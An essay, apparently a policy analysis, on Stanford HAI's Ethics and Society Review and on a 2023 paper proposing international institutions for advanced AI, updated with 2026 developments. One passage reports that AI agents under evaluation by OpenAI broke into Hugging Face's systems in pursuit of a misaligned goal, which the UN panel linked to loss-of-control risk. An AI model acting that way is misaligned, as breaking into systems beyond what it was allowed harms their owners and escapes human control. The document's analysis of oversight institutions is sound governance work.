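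Yet a panel that approves everything may be coaching researchers well or may have low standards. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues cite research on corporate compliance programs, which can end up existing for show without improving behavior. An engineer who went through several rounds with the ESR called the last one "busy work" because the questions would not change the research. In a survey, 73% of respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. That gives them a reason to cooperate, but a review done only for show could offer the same benefit.

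About 20 of the 26 researchers who responded agreed that the panel should be given the power to reject proposals. Engineers were more hesitant in the interviews. One feared that funders would start adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit, and another thought that ethically troubling questions might be the ones most in need of study. A medical researcher noted that an IRB gets into trouble if it approves harmful experiments, whereas the ESR faces no such consequences and so has a weaker claim to authority.

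The founders respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers can get money elsewhere. This is a good answer while the ESR covers one funder, but it weakens as the model spreads, and they acknowledge that a wider system would need more thought. They also concede that the panel has no members from the communities the research might affect, which is awkward because the panel so often tells researchers to consult those communities.

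The panel's coaching and its power to refuse funding work better together. Researchers engage with the panel partly because HAI has not yet released their money, much as taxpayers in Levi's theory choose to pay but know that the state can punish them if they don't. The ESR would be more convincing if it had refused someone funding, or had at least published its standard for doing so.

### The ESR since its first year

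By November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funds. Levi and six colleagues gave these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by Stanford HAI (2024). They wrote that researchers and panelists identified bias as a risk in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These percentages don't measure how often harm followed. The signers add that when precautions are inadequate, the ESR tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but they don't say how often this has happened.

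One project, which aimed to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, had effects well beyond its own grant. While using the examples in the ESR's instructions, its researchers realized that someone could use the same tool to find harmful substances. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR for help.

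Magnus said in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers were asking how to prevent misuse and "had no idea of what to do." The ESR didn't have an answer either, so he and others wrote a framework for biomedical research, *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024). It covers drug and chemical discovery, artificial patient data, and sensors that monitor patients. Its recommendations include restricting access to risky models, checking the data behind them, and having a way to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. Levi is twentieth of its 22 authors and Magnus was a co-lead author, so the paper is better evidence of what the ESR led to than of Levi's own views on biomedicine.

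This is also the best argument that the ESR is a source of knowledge. A single team could easily have treated misuse as a problem peculiar to its own project, but a panel that saw many projects could recognize a gap in the guidance and get people to work on it.

The letter to NSF was an attempt to spread the practice. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in merit review, its process for choosing what to fund. NSF (2024) asked the public for advice. Levi and her co-signers proposed that applicants, who already have to describe how their work could benefit society, should also describe how it could harm society. Reviewers would judge the potential for harm and the team's ability to deal with it. The letter suggested adding one or two suitable reviewers, because a separate panel would be expensive.

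That would be cheaper than the ESR, but it would give up one of the ESR's protections. At Stanford, HAI judges the science before the ESR sees a project. If NSF's reviewers considered science and ethics together, they might produce the combined score that the engineer feared and leave less room for the back-and-forth that researchers valued. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* is now archived, so the consultation is over, but that doesn't show whether NSF took the advice.

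In 2021 the founders hoped that other universities and companies would copy the ESR. The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR had begun expanding beyond HAI and had received one-off requests for advice, and that Waeiss had introduced a mock review into a course on designing AI. Outside Stanford, *Vulnerability in research ethics* cites the ESR as a successful example in urging funders to require ethical reflection, and *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Participatory Science* offers HAI's review as a model for public health. These recommendations don't show that another university has adopted it. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) is more cautious. It describes the ESR as an attempt and concludes that such measures have raised awareness but still have "a long way to go" in changing research practice.

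The review has become routine at Stanford HAI. HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 awards of up to $75,000, with proposals due in August 2026. Applicants still had to submit a one-page ESR statement, and HAI now lists the ESR's recommendations among its selection criteria.

Follow-up looks weaker. In 2021 the founders were arranging for researchers to update the ESR in their annual grant reports, because projects change. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but it doesn't mention the promises researchers made to the ESR. Reporting whether they kept those promises would add only a few lines, and it would give the ESR evidence that its first-year survey couldn't provide.

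## Which international institutions for advanced AI did Levi and her co-authors describe, and what exists now?

Stanford's HAI could make researchers complete an ethics review because it controlled their grant money. No institution has similar power over all the companies and governments that build advanced AI. In July 2023, Levi and ten co-authors considered what international bodies could do about this in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes four possible institutions and the problems each would face. It uses "advanced AI" to mean highly capable, general-purpose systems.

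The lead author, Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind. Levi is listed tenth, but this reveals little about her role because the names after the first three are in alphabetical order. The authors don't state who contributed what. Levi signed the paper, but crediting any particular argument in it to her would be a mistake.

Five of the eleven authors list an affiliation with a leading AI company. Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe were at Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage was at OpenAI, while Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Toronto, was also an independent contractor for OpenAI. They knew how developers work, but their companies had a stake in what the paper proposed, because one institution would set standards for these companies, another might buy technology from them, and a third would need access to their models. The paper's warning that an international laboratory could draw safety researchers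 away from companies may be right, but it also serves the companies' interests.

### The case for acting across borders

Many societies lack the computing power, internet service or trained people to benefit from advanced AI, and developers may neglect needs that are unprofitable to meet. Inconsistent national rules could also slow the spread of useful systems, because companies may not want to sell in countries with unsuitable rules.

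Harm from AI crosses borders too. Someone in one country can use a model from another to design a dangerous chemical or write malicious software, so a state that regulates its own developers well can still be harmed by another state's lax regulation. States competing for an advantage also have a reason to regulate their own developers lightly.

Cross-border harm may become harder to control as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and regulators might have to watch hundreds of groups instead of a few companies.

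The paper sorts the possible responses into eight functions and lists which of four objectives each would serve. A dash in the table means the authors don't expect the function to serve that objective.

| Function | Spread benefits | Harmonize rules | Make AI safe | Manage rivalry between states | Proposed institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | – | – | Maybe | – | AI Safety Project |
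| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | – | Yes | – | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | – | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and enable access | Yes | – | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety standards | – | Yes | Yes | – | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Help countries apply standards | – | Yes | Yes | – | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
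| Monitor compliance | – | – | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips, data and models | – | – | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Monitoring and the control of inputs are the only functions rated as definitely useful for managing rivalry between states. They are also the most intrusive, so the states that most need them are probably the least willing to accept them.

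Levi and her co-authors say their list is incomplete, and they don't argue that their grouping is the most promising. Existing bodies could take on some of the roles, and one institution could combine several.

### A scientific commission

The Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Experts would assess the research and try to agree on AI's opportunities and risks. Governments that share an understanding of a danger are more likely to act on it together, and with advanced AI they may have to act before any harm occurs.

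The IPCC has much more research to draw on, though. Its then-latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023. Politics is another difficulty. Governments review the IPCC's key documents line by line, and any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. The science of AI is less mature, so it would be harder to hold governments to it when they want different wording. Broad membership would make a commission more legitimate but could also make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues call the objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubt that a commission could build consensus effectively and suggest that less official panels might respond faster.

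This model has come the closest of the four to existing. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts from all regions. The panel released its first report on July 1, 2026, covering subjects from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Levi's co-authors in 2023, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His role is not evidence that the paper led to the panel, and the paper itself cites a 2018 proposal for such a body.

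The panel has already shown that an official body can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel released its assessment on September 21. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Agreeing on a single incident is easier, however, than agreeing on AI's effects on the world economy.

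The panel also has critics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the July report, in an attempt at neutrality, defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Yet the same report identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. Salvaggio worries that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raises a broader problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and that an institution loses its authority when it fails to balance the two.

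The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is closer to the less official kind of panel. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominate advisers, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it. Bengio therefore has a leading role in two scientific assessments of AI, which should help them agree but makes them less independent of each other.

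### A standards organization, and the example of aviation

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check whether they comply. Ho and colleagues describe several ways to check, some more intrusive than others. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, go further and monitor whether countries have adopted good rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and an AI organization could do something partly similar by detecting and inspecting large data centers.

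An obvious problem is getting countries to join, and aviation offers one possible solution. According to Ho and colleagues, states bar flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification, so a country that ignores the standards loses access to other countries' airspace. States might similarly refuse to import AI from countries that a Governance Organization has not certified.

Suppose weak safety rules save a country's developers $1 billion a year. If the countries that insist on certification buy $6 billion of those developers' exports each year, staying outside the system costs far more than it saves. If they buy only $500 million, the country is better off staying outside. The mechanism therefore works only once enough large markets have joined, and the first few countries have to join before then.

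It would also be harder to enforce than a flight ban. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it, but people can download a model or use one over the internet. A country that bars the best foreign models also gives up their benefits, which is a large loss if only a few countries make such models. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary of the paper, Ho (2023) accepts that AI technologies "will be unlike aviation, particle physics, or nuclear technology."

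Speed is a second problem, since international standards take years to set and a leading model can be outdated within a year. Billions of people use AI in some form, so the organization would also have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate. A small club of like-minded states could move faster, but might find it harder to bring in other states later. If a treaty restricted what states themselves develop, governments would also fear that rivals were cheating and that inspectors would expose their secrets. Automated monitoring of large training runs might reduce the fear of exposure, but negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

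Levi and her co-authors conclude that an international organization may be valuable if advanced AI poses global risks that countries can't defend against alone, but they don't know which procedures would make it both legitimate and effective.

No such organization exists in December 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because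 governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so someone else will have to pursue the proposal.

The talks could take place at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice and first met in Geneva in July 2026. It can bring governments together, but it isn't a regulator.

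A smaller group had already made commitments in Paris on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves much room for disagreement.

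The declaration, also known as the Paris Call, sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

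Aviation-style enforcement would need a standard, someone to check compliance and a penalty for staying out. The Paris signatories have begun work on the first two, but Google, Meta and the two most important countries face no penalty for staying out. This makes it harder to secure what Levi calls contingent consent, because those who comply can't be confident that others are doing their share. In September President Trump instead brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

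### A partnership to share AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that can't build it. Its main precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which pools money from governments and other donors, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. Gavi also uses advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a vaccine on agreed terms if a company develops it. The Collaborative could use the same approach to pay for products such as an AI medical assistant in a language that few wealthy customers speak. It could also train local staff and negotiate lower prices.

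Ho and colleagues add a more speculative purpose. Countries might accept strict safety rules, or limits on military AI, in return for access to the Collaborative's technology. A neutral group with strong AI of its own might also make countries less afraid of falling behind in a race. It could also use its models defensively, for example to repair weaknesses in power grids or water systems before attackers find them.

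But lack of access is often the smaller part of the problem. A clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff gains little from a cheaper model, and the money might do more good in an ordinary development program. Advanced AI is also dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds security weaknesses for engineers to repair can also find them for a criminal, whereas a vaccine can't easily become a weapon. The authors conclude that a Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits, but they question whether it would compete well with other forms of aid and whether it could share powerful technology while controlling it.

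The Paris signatories acknowledged a version of this danger in open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This gives researchers and poorer countries access without a Collaborative, but users can remove the safeguards.

No equivalent of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, exists yet for frontier AI. The closest is perhaps Current AI, a partnership that governments, foundations and companies launched at a Paris summit in February 2025 with an initial $400 million to support AI in the public interest. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI. They also called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Regional pools would address the shortage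 of computing power and let countries choose their own models, but they wouldn't supply the training and infrastructure that Ho and colleagues consider just as important.

### A joint safety laboratory

The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would follow the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Countries would pool money and computing power, and AI companies would agree to provide their models. The economic argument is that safety research is a public good, so everyone benefits from it and each company or country has a reason to let others pay for it.

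The Project might draw researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems. It might also struggle to get access to models, because companies would fear that visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments for company researchers and different levels of access for different work. A team testing a model for dangerous behavior can often send it questions from outside. Researchers studying its internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. Even with these remedies, the authors say it "remains to be seen" whether a joint laboratory is the best way to do safety research.

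Governments instead have a network of national bodies, launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want such networks to help make evaluation methods and results comparable across countries. This work is useful and costs much less than a laboratory would, but each institute still depends on its own staff and on whatever access it can get from companies.

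There are good reasons to doubt that the UN could run a CERN for AI. CERN is not a UN body. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which suits particle physics. A safety laboratory would have to keep dangerous models secret, and Ho and colleagues suggest restricting its membership for that reason. They expect governments worried about AI, such as those of the United States and Britain at the time, to lead the effort with companies and civil society groups. A UN laboratory would face pressure to admit every member state, including rivals who suspect one another of wanting to steal the technology. Physicists needed CERN because no single university could afford its machines, whereas AI companies already have the computers and models.

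### One agency or many overlapping bodies?

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the world was more likely to develop a "regime complex" for AI than a single institution. In international relations, the term means a set of overlapping bodies and agreements with no clear hierarchy. Climate policy works this way, through UN treaties, development banks and smaller groups of countries. One agency would struggle to cover everything because AI has so many uses and governments disagree about it so much.

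So far their prediction looks right. The UN has a scientific panel and a forum for debate, national institutes compare their tests, and some countries and companies have signed the Paris Call. The Paris text refers to the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." Guterres described the protections against AI risks as fragmented.

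Ho and colleagues, who thank Patrick for discussion and input, don't really disagree, because they never propose a single agency and allow for many ways of dividing the work. Overlap has some advantages. If UN negotiations stall, smaller groups can still test models and warn one another about incidents. Countries can also compare what works.

But a regime complex is weak on enforcement. If several AI bodies issue different standards, a developer can follow the most lenient one and still claim to comply, whereas an airline can't expect every airport to accept the easiest safety standard. The common baselines and testing methods that Guterres called for would help, and they wouldn't require a world AI agency. The national institutes could run the tests and the scientific panel could assess the evidence, if governments agreed to recognize the same results. For the aviation mechanism to work,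 governments would also have to agree to close their markets to developers who failed.
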